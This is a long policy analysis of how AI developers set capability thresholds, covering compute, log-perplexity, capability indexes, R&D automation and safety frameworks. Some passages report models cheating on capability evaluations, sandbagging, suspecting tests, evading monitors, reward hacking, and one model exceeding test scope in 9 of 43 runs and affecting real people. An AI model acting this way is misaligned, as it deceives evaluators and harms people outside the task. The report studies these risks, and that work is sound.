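Such a cut-off will miss more models as training methods improve. Nesov roughly estimates that training Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and he thinks methods that became available later in 2026 achieve about three times as much per operation. A developer using them could train an equally capable model with about 10^26 operations, which is at the cut-off. If methods become k times as efficient, lawmakers have to divide the cut-off by k to keep covering models of the same capability. Kaplan expects that a developer could soon stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research.

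Ranking models by training compute can also put them in the wrong order of capability. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-4.5 very likely took more compute than its successor, GPT-5, because OpenAI used a smaller model for GPT-5 and concentrated on the later stages of training. A compute threshold between the two would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to GPT-5.

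Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the legal cut-off to 10^25 FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks the lower figure might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, though McCandlish can't see his competitors' figures. The lower cut-off would also help only temporarily, since a tenfold gain in efficiency would cancel it. He wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of each training run.

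### Log-perplexity

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To calculate log-perplexity, evaluators take a text the model has never seen, look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

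N is the number of tokens, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second token given the first, and so on. A lower score is better, and a model that gave every token a probability of 1 would score 0. Researchers also call the score cross-entropy, or pretraining loss when they measure it at the end of pretraining.

Suppose a model predicts the line of code "x = 0" as three tokens, giving "x" a probability of 0.2, then "=" 0.8, then "0" 0.5. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.61, 0.22 and 0.69. Their sum is about 2.53, and dividing by three gives a log-perplexity of 0.84. A better model might give the same tokens 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6, for a log-perplexity of 0.61. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. For the weaker model it is about 2.3, equivalent on average to a choice between 2.3 equally likely tokens.

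The test text has to be new to the model, or a good score may only show that it memorised the text. OpenAI uses its own internal code. In a conversation excerpted in *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on the model of that name, its staff called this code their best test text because they know it isn't in circulation.

Pachocki's essay gave values on this test for several generations of models. If the values use natural logarithms, as is usual, each can be converted into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

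| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

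These small steps compound over a long text. The difference between 0.91 and 0.76 is 0.15 per token, which adds up to 15 over 100 tokens. The later model therefore gives the correct passage a probability e^15, or about three million, times as high as GPT-4 does.

Pachocki argues that new abilities emerge as a model's log-perplexity falls, even though nobody trained for them specifically. He notes that benchmarks stop being informative over time, while log-perplexity has remained informative since GPT-2. He reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models, and he thinks it could help produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it did in mathematics. He expects that alignment research would probably not keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they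 will not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a stated milestone.

The record gives good reason to expect something new at 0.70 but very little idea of what it will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value. Pachocki says much the same. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a precaution against abilities that people cannot yet describe, and it would lack the first part of a full commitment, which is a named harm.

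### The weaknesses Pachocki lists

One of the four problems Pachocki names with his own measure is that developers use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data, so their numbers can't be compared directly. Microsoft showed a way around this by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, with OpenAI's permission. Mowshowitz reports a result of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison also depended on both companies dividing text into tokens in the same way.

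A model's log-perplexity depends on how it divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 100-byte passage equally well, each with a total error of 20. If one divides the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte instead, which is the total error divided by the number of bytes and by ln 2, or about 0.29 for both models. The choice of text would still matter. Pachocki concedes that a test made of code understates the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on.

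Log-perplexity also doesn't correspond to a task that anyone cares about, and it leaves out progress made after pretraining. For example, step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its log-perplexity.

The last is that nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach. Some text is unpredictable even for a perfect predictor, so the floor is above zero. If it is 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23 percent of the error that a model could still eliminate. If it is 0.65, the same step removes 55 percent. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the value to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. If so, limits set at equal intervals would allow larger and larger jumps in intelligence between them.

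### Kaplan's counterexamples

Kaplan's main objection concerns the gains that come after pretraining. He compared OpenAI's published loss figures with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index, and 机器之心 reports the results:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

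An agreement not to train models with a loss below 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Any limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have had the same effect. A limit of 0.903 would also have ruled out o3, but would still have allowed o1. No limit on loss could have separated o1 from GPT-4o, because their losses are equal, even though their index scores differ by 15.5 points. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, in Anthropic's units, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

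The loss limit can be partly defended. In Pachocki's account, pretraining creates abilities that later training brings out. GPT-4.5 was the better predictor, so intensive reinforcement learning might have produced a stronger reasoning model from it than from o3's base model. If so, a limit that GPT-4.5 reached first would have reflected what a developer could soon make from it. The defence is only partial because a commitment also has to cover existing models, and o3 already had its abilities.

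The mismatch between loss and capability also lasted for years. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The growth rate of Epoch AI's index nearly doubled during that period. In 2026 the mismatch reversed. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly 4 to 10 times as fast since the start of the year, without a comparable acceleration in Epoch AI's index. Someone who watched only the loss would have seen almost no progress from 2023 to 2025 and then might have overestimated progress in 2026.

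Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against using loss alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal to base limits on perplexity "and other measurements", which could include the index.

It is hard to tell whether either scientist favours a measure that suits his employer. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that these values and OpenAI's are based on different data and use different units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the curves. Outsiders therefore can't work out which company would reach a common limit first.

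### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people use it as a target, because they find ways to improve the number without improving what it was supposed to measure. Usually the incentive is to score higher, but under a capability threshold a developer benefits when its model looks less capable than it is.

Kaplan thinks a developer could easily make pretraining loss look worse without weakening the finished model. It could change how it lowers the learning rate towards the end of a run, add other objectives to next-token prediction, use a type of model that generates text differently, or neglect to match the format of the test text. The developer might have innocent reasons for any of these choices. It would also give up almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss.

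A developer could lower its score on an index only by selling a worse product or misreporting the results, and Kaplan expects auditors to catch misreporting more easily. This argument is stronger for models on public sale than for internal ones, because no customer would notice a half-hearted test of an internal model. Internal models are also the most likely to speed up AI research. By November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3, almost seven points above Fable 5.2.

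A limit on pretraining might change how developers build models as well as how they report on them. They could take a smaller, cheaper base model and apply far more reinforcement learning. Kaplan adds that they could move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't count it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could use the time under the limit to look for better ways to train, and then advance faster than before when the limit rose.

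Kaplan considers heavy reinforcement learning the more dangerous route. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of task environments, and a mistake in one of them can encourage reward hacking, which contributed to the July attack on Hugging Face. Kaplan also presented scores from an automated audit of four Claude models, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. The scores fell as the pretrained models became larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

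That evidence is thin, as Kaplan admits. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved well. The comparison involves models of different sizes, and it doesn't show what happens when a developer applies more reinforcement learning to the same base model. Other results suggest that developers can reduce cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a benchmark of 25 scenarios from the security company Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 percent of the time, and several other developers' models cheated more than 10 percent of the time. Even a low rate adds up, though, because agents have many chances to cheat each day.

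Leaving pretraining unlimited also has a drawback. Kaplan accepts that models with lower loss are harder to monitor because they can do more reasoning without writing it down. He thinks the models that monitor them can improve at the same rate, but he has no proof. He argues convincingly that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage more reinforcement learning, but it is still unclear whether the result would be more dangerous overall.

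### How much AI research AI does

Some warnings concern the speed of AI development. If AI builds better AI, each generation could speed up the development of the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025 by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says experts disagree about how likely a dramatic acceleration is. It still recommends preparing now, because some plausible scenarios lead to extreme risk.

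In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure called the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI takes no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does all of it without a human. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.

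Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, and found that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work. None of the measured work had reached AL5. A developer that used the share of work led by AI as a trigger, but measured it only twice a year, could have missed the entire rise between February and August.

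AI's share of the work differs from the gain in speed it produces. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74 percent of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. AI's help with the rest could raise that figure, while time spent supervising AI and correcting its mistakes would lower it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the gain from the amount of code merged. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Research output may not have grown as much as code, but if the code was of similar quality and no wordier, Kwa's models all implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. According to Globaia, METR later studied the pace of research at Anthropic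 directly and estimated that it had about doubled.

Anthropic wants other developers to publish similar figures but acknowledges, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks. A limit based on the share of work that AI leads would also be subject to Goodhart's law, because a company could have an employee approve a few extra steps and classify the task as collaboration without slowing the research. The time it takes to achieve a given research result would be harder to disguise, although outsiders would need access to the company's records to check it.

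### Which measure suits which warning

When a warning names a skill, a direct test of that skill should decide whether the safeguards apply. This holds for Karnofsky's weapons example and for the claim that agents could seize and hold a large network. A high index score or a low loss is a good reason to run the test sooner, but neither shows that a model can coach a novice in making a weapon or keep control of a stolen machine.

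The Anthropic and OpenAI employees worry about what models conceal, so developers also need to test models' behaviour directly, in addition to their skills. Kaplan suggests testing whether models can evade the systems that monitor them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, developers should compare the results with records of how they behave in real use.

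Log-perplexity is most useful for Pachocki's warning that models will soon have abilities nobody has thought to test for, since no direct test can exist for them. A sharp fall in loss gives developers some notice while the model is still at an early stage. They also need an index for the abilities that reinforcement learning adds. Under a rule that applied whenever loss fell below 0.89 or the index rose above 140, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 would have triggered a response, but GPT-4o would not.

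Warnings about recursive self-improvement require measures of AI's share of research and of how much faster the research goes, since a model could speed up AI development a great deal without being able to build a weapon. Compute has the more modest use of deciding which developers must run tests at all. The cut-off for testing can be low, and lawmakers can lower it further as methods improve, because including a harmless model only leads to a round of testing. An error is much more serious when the same number decides whether a company must stop training.

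## Setting the threshold and testing against it

After choosing a measure, a developer has to decide which result will require it to act. It can start from a level of risk people would accept and work out the corresponding capability, or it can ask experts which abilities would make a particular attack possible. Developers have mostly asked experts, because nobody has reliable numbers for deriving a threshold from risk.

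### From acceptable risk to a capability

Aviation regulators set a maximum chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that they can do this because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail.

An equivalent calculation for AI would begin by saying what counts as a catastrophe. Britain's National Risk Register uses more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Suppose, purely for illustration, that people would accept an extra risk of 1 in 1,000 a year that a model leads to one attack on that scale. Suppose also that ten people a year would seriously try with the model's help, and that 1 in 50 of them would get the materials without the police noticing.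 The most that the model may add to each such person's chance of success is then:

c = R / (N × m) = 0.001 / (10 × 0.02) = 0.005

R is the acceptable risk, N is the number of people who try each year, and m is the share who get the materials. The threshold is half a percentage point if ten people try each year and 5 percentage points if only one does. Nobody knows which number is more accurate, so the threshold is far less exact than it looks. Someone also has to choose R, and the Frontier Model Forum thinks that choice needs discussion well beyond the companies.

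Relying on expert judgement avoids most of these numbers. Specialists work out how an attacker might use a model and identify the abilities the attack would require. Meta's example was "PhD level proficiency in biology" in a scenario about biological weapons. The Forum describes the resulting capability threshold as a compromise. It is more closely tied to the danger than a count of computing operations and easier to measure than risk.

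The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes the capability threshold, which concerns the model alone, from an outcome threshold. The outcome threshold determines whether a model that has crossed the capability threshold is safe enough to release or train further, taking into account the safeguards in place and the world it enters. For example, a model that can coach a novice in making a weapon has crossed the capability threshold, but it may still be acceptable under the outcome threshold if its developer can reliably stop people from getting that coaching.

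Either kind needs a baseline. A developer can compare its model with what people could do at a fixed date, or with everything already available, including rival models. The second option allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If five models in a row each add 1 percentage point to an attacker's chance of success, none exceeds a 2-point limit, but together they add 5. A fixed date prevents this, and Anthropic used 2023 for its initial assessments. But a developer may then have to hold back a model that adds nothing to what attackers can already get elsewhere.

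### Why most thresholds are verbal

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, compared the frameworks that five developers had in force in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta mostly described their thresholds in words. The Institute found no clear link between Anthropic's and OpenAI's descriptions and particular tests.

xAI did publish numbers. Its model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. But xAI didn't connect either figure to a threat or to a safeguard. The first figure also measures whether the model refuses, so a model with expert knowledge and good refusal training would pass.

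Developers have decent reasons to define thresholds in words rather than test scores. Experts can describe a dangerous ability more easily than they can say which score corresponds to it, and a score loses its meaning once the test becomes too easy for models. Publishing details can also help attackers. Anthropic shared its list of specific weapons capabilities only with selected organisations, and Meta withheld the full breakdown of its threat scenarios.

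The drawback of describing a threshold in words is that people disagree about what the words mean. In April 2026 Anthropic had to clarify its threshold for automated AI research because readers had found its language about doubling the rate of progress unclear. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to that threshold and to the one for novel weapons. A developer could keep the verbal description and add a test result at which it will presume that a model fits the description. The European Union's code of practice similarly calls for measurable thresholds, with safety margins for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail.

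### Alert thresholds

Safeguards take time to build, so a developer that waits for the capability threshold before starting work will be late. An alert threshold is a lower level at which it begins fuller testing and starts to prepare. The distance between the two levels should cover the progress that models make during the preparation, plus the error in the test:

distance = (rate of progress × time to build safeguards) + test error

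Suppose the best score on a capability index rises 14 points a year, safeguards take four months to build, and the test may be off by 3 points. In four months the best score rises by about 4.7 points, and a model may be 3 points stronger than its score. The alert should therefore be about 8 points below the threshold. If progress is twice as fast, the best score rises by about 9.3 points in the same four months, and the alert should be about 12 points below.

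This assumes that the developer notices at once when a model reaches the alert. If it tests only every two months, a model can reach the alert the day after a test, and the developer loses up to two months of preparation. Adding that delay gives these distances:

| Illustrative case | Progress to allow for | Test error | Alert below threshold by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year, continuous testing | 4.7 | 3 | about 8 points |
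| 28 points a year, continuous testing | 9.3 | 3 | about 12 points |
| 14 points a year, a test every two months | 7 | 3 | 10 points |
| 28 points a year, a test every two months | 14 | 3 | 17 points |

The rate of progress is the hardest number to get right. In November 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that models' performance on hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that AISI had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months by May 2026. When a measure doubles at regular intervals, the margin needed for a given preparation time is a proportion of the threshold. If the threshold is set at hacking tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours, and preparation takes four months, the slower estimate puts the alert at about 17 hours and the faster one at about 13, before any allowance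 for test error. If the faster estimate is right, a developer that used the slower one would start preparing too late.

Models also improve in jumps. A new model may score below the alert in one test and above the threshold in the next, leaving no time to prepare. The developer can reduce that risk by testing the model while it is still in training. Otherwise it has to be willing to keep the finished model out of use until the safeguards are ready.

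### Choices in testing

A test just before release comes too late for some dangers, because thieves can steal the weights earlier and employees may already be using the model as an agent. Developers therefore need results before anyone uses a model internally, and again when it changes. In May 2026, about a month after Claude Mythos Preview launched, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model. Shah reports that this checkpoint completed a simulated network attack that no model had completed before. A test result from April would have been out of date, even though the model had the same name.

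Elicitation, which means getting the most out of a model, can matter as much as timing. AISI limited these tests to 2.5 million tokens per attempt to compare models. It has used up to 100 million in experiments and expects recent models to do better with more. The lower limit is reasonable for comparison, but results under it can't establish that a model lacks an ability. To establish that, evaluators should match the money, patience and tools of the attacker the threshold is concerned with, and allow for better tools that may appear before the next test.

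Evaluators must also decide whether to remove a model's refusals before testing it. A model that refuses to answer gets a low score regardless of its capabilities, and refusals offer no protection once someone has stolen the weights. A test against a capability threshold should therefore use a version without refusals, while a test against an outcome threshold should use the version the public will get.

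Testing a model without safeguards can itself cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards off and internet access on, the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. That seems right, since evaluators can still test a model with its refusals off in an environment isolated from the internet.

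A model that fails once may succeed on the next try. The newer Mythos checkpoint completed the previously unsolved attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time has a 70 percent chance of failing a single attempt, but only about a 3 percent chance of failing ten in a row. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time still has a 35 percent chance of failing all ten. Evaluators would need 29 failures in a row to be 95 percent confident that a model's success rate was below 10 percent. Rare successes matter if an attacker can retry easily, so a threshold should specify the number of attempts.

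Evaluators should also look at how a model succeeded, because a model that finds the answer by a shortcut can seem more capable than it is. National Law Review's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They “Cheat”* reports AISI's finding that every model it tested tried to cheat in capability evaluations. When AISI asked the models about it, they admitted the behaviour and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI believes that no cheating succeeded undetected in the results it reported, but says its monitor may have missed some attempts.

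Finally, someone has to declare that a model has crossed the threshold. In a 2024 discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one critic objected that employees would design the tests as they went and send a report to the chief executive, who had a huge incentive to release the model. Another participant doubted that the earlier policy had fixed the tests in advance either. Who makes the judgment matters more now, because developers increasingly run many tests and judge the results as a whole. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz thinks this approach works at a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely at one that wants only the appearance of safety.

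The judgement can also be hard for outsiders to accept. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputed Anthropic's own judgement about its AI research threshold. One way to deal with the developer's conflict of interest is to let either the developer or an outside evaluator declare that a model has crossed the threshold, but require both to agree before declaring that it is below.

### False alarms and misses

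If a developer wrongly concludes that a model is dangerous, much of the harm falls on people who wanted to use it for legitimate work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2 block most biology research tasks and pass the requests to an older model. But early testing showed about 40 percent fewer biology blocks than with the previous version, and research organisations can apply for a less restricted version. Repeated false alarms may also make people ignore the next alarm. Bengio and colleagues add that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

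If testing misses a dangerous model, that model goes without the safeguards it needs. The model may do no harm for months, but if the developer has released the weights, nobody can take them back.

A developer can compare the two errors with a rule. Let F be the cost of acting and M the expected loss from leaving a dangerous model unprotected. If the action removes that loss, it is worth taking when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds F/M. To use invented figures, suppose safeguards cost $1 billion, and a dangerous model without them has a 2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. M is then $20 billion, and the safeguards are worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 5 percent. A pause that cost $15 billion and removed the same risk would be worthwhile only above 75 percent. The same test result can therefore justify safeguards but not a pause.

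### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment much like the one Karnofsky had proposed. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked without human guidance in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

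The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The staff who assessed the work didn't know who was in which group. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) did so. The difference was not statistically significant.

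The AI group did better in some other respects. In that group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small hindrance and a large benefit.

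So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. With four successes among 77 people, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13 percent.

The trial is good evidence that written tests can exaggerate how much a model helps a beginner. The models had scored well on biology benchmarks, but they often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A high score on a written test should therefore trigger an alert and a more realistic trial, but it shouldn't by itself establish that a model has crossed the threshold.

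The trial doesn't show that today's models are below the threshold. It tested models from mid-2025 with people who had four hours of training in using them, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, so their success rates are weak evidence of whether they could have made a real weapon.

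The control group, using only the internet, would have crossed a threshold of "novices succeed more than 5 percent of the time". A threshold for this kind of test therefore needs to specify how much the model adds, and compared with what.

### Models that suspect a test

Low scores can also mislead if the model suspects it is being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

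That is another reason not to assume that a model will behave as well in real use as it does in a test. But the 96 percent figure doesn't show whether the model believed the possibility it considered, or acted differently as a result. It also doesn't show that the model can tell a test from real use, because it might consider the same possibility just as often in real conversations.

Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring an effect. In 43 percent of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, its investigators found signs inside the model that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 32 percent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the model became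 more careful, less honest or just more talkative.

Capability tests have a narrower version of the problem, called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic thinks a model could do this on its own or because a person told it to, perhaps to improve its chances of release. The finding about Mythos 5.2 makes a low score less reassuring, because a model can fail a task on purpose, though it isn't evidence that Mythos 5.2 did so. A model can't solve a task that is beyond it, so once evaluators have ruled out cheating, a success is stronger evidence than a failure.

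### When the test is inconclusive

Developers now often cannot establish or rule out a dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. In October 2026, Google applied mitigations to Gemini 4 Argon after concluding that it "cannot rule out" that the model was approaching thresholds in cybersecurity and biology (quoted by Mowshowitz).

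One reason to treat the threshold as crossed after an inconclusive test is that the remaining chance of danger will often be more than 5 percent, which is enough to make safeguards worthwhile under the illustrative figures above. Another is that counting an unclear result as a pass would reward careless testing, because the company that looked least carefully would release its model first.

Presuming that a model has crossed the threshold until tests show otherwise is a problem because it's hard to prove that a model can't do something. As models become too capable for quick tests to clear them, every new one may fall under the presumption, and the threshold will no longer separate the dangerous models from the rest. Legitimate users would face the restrictions indefinitely. As Anthropic found, a presumption is also a weak argument for getting the rest of the industry to act. And if a long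 trial can't clear a model before its successor arrives, the developer has little reason to pay for the trial.

These are good objections to leaving the presumption vague, but they don't justify treating an unclear result as a pass. A developer should treat the threshold as crossed, apply the safeguards and record the crossing as presumed rather than demonstrated. It should also say beforehand what evidence would lift the presumption. If the threshold were a 10 percent success rate, it would be enough for 29 well-supported novices to all fail a task no harder than the real one, provided that the evaluators had also checked for sandbagging. The presumption is enough to justify a short delay while the developer finishes the safeguards or runs a better test, but a long halt needs stronger evidence because it is much more burdensome.

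## Writing the safety standard a developer must meet

Once a developer treats a threshold as crossed, it has to know which safeguards are good enough to continue. In Karnofsky's weapons example, the standard was that a determined user reliably fails to get the advice. Two people could agree on that wording and still disagree about whether one success in a thousand attempts violates it. Standards come in four main forms: a list of safeguards, a required result, a safety case and a research milestone. They differ in how easily an outsider could tell whether the developer had met them.

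### Four forms of standard

A list of required safeguards is the simplest kind of standard to check. In October 2024 Anthropic published one for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. An employee who wanted access to the model's weights would need a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval. The company would also sweep its offices for surveillance devices and plant fake weights to catch intruders. Anthropic called this a non-binding plan, but a binding list would look much the same. An auditor with access to the offices and computer systems could check each item, but still wouldn't know whether the safeguards worked together, because a thief might find a route the list didn't cover.

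A standard can instead name a result and leave the method open. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. The deadline was 1 January 2027. Anthropic built an automated system, compared its findings with those from bounties held between April and September, and in October declared the goal met.

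To check that, an outsider would need both sets of findings and a rule for comparing them. Anthropic's rule was that its own findings should be "more substantial in aggregate", and the company itself judged how many minor jailbreaks equal a serious one. The result also depends on the bounty hunters, because the goal would have been easy to reach if few skilled people had taken part.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that developers usually argue in these cases that the model can't do the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model is unlikely to try. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 has this structure. Its section on misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.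 Readers can dispute each claim, but the company meets the standard when whoever judges the case accepts it. Outsiders therefore need to know who judges the case and be able to read the judge's reasons. A reviewer may accept the conclusion but doubt the argument. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that METR questioned the method of a risk report while affirming that the risk was low.

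Finally, a standard can require a research milestone, something that scientists must learn to do before development continues. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. A developer can usually meet a list by spending money, but spending can't guarantee a discovery, so a milestone could delay development for an unknown time. Unless somebody specifies beforehand what the successor must be able to do, an outsider couldn't recognise it, and any new monitoring technique might qualify.

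### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

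| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Known chemical or biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical" levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research; lower "tracked" levels for some risks |
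| Before release | For weapons, protections at least as strong as its present ones; for misaligned AI, a published account of the risk and the monitoring | At High, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Remaining risk at an "acceptable" level and adequate security for the weights; at Critical, a safety case too |
| Before further training | No fixed condition; promises to delay highly capable models only in certain competitive situations | At High, security controls; at Critical, safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Adequate security for the weights |
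| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and a separate trust if the case relies heavily on the risk from rivals' models | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Google, through its internal governance |

All three documents describe the standard loosely instead of setting a pass mark. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Google must make it "acceptable", and Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that it has contained the danger. In each case, people inside the company decide whether it has done enough.

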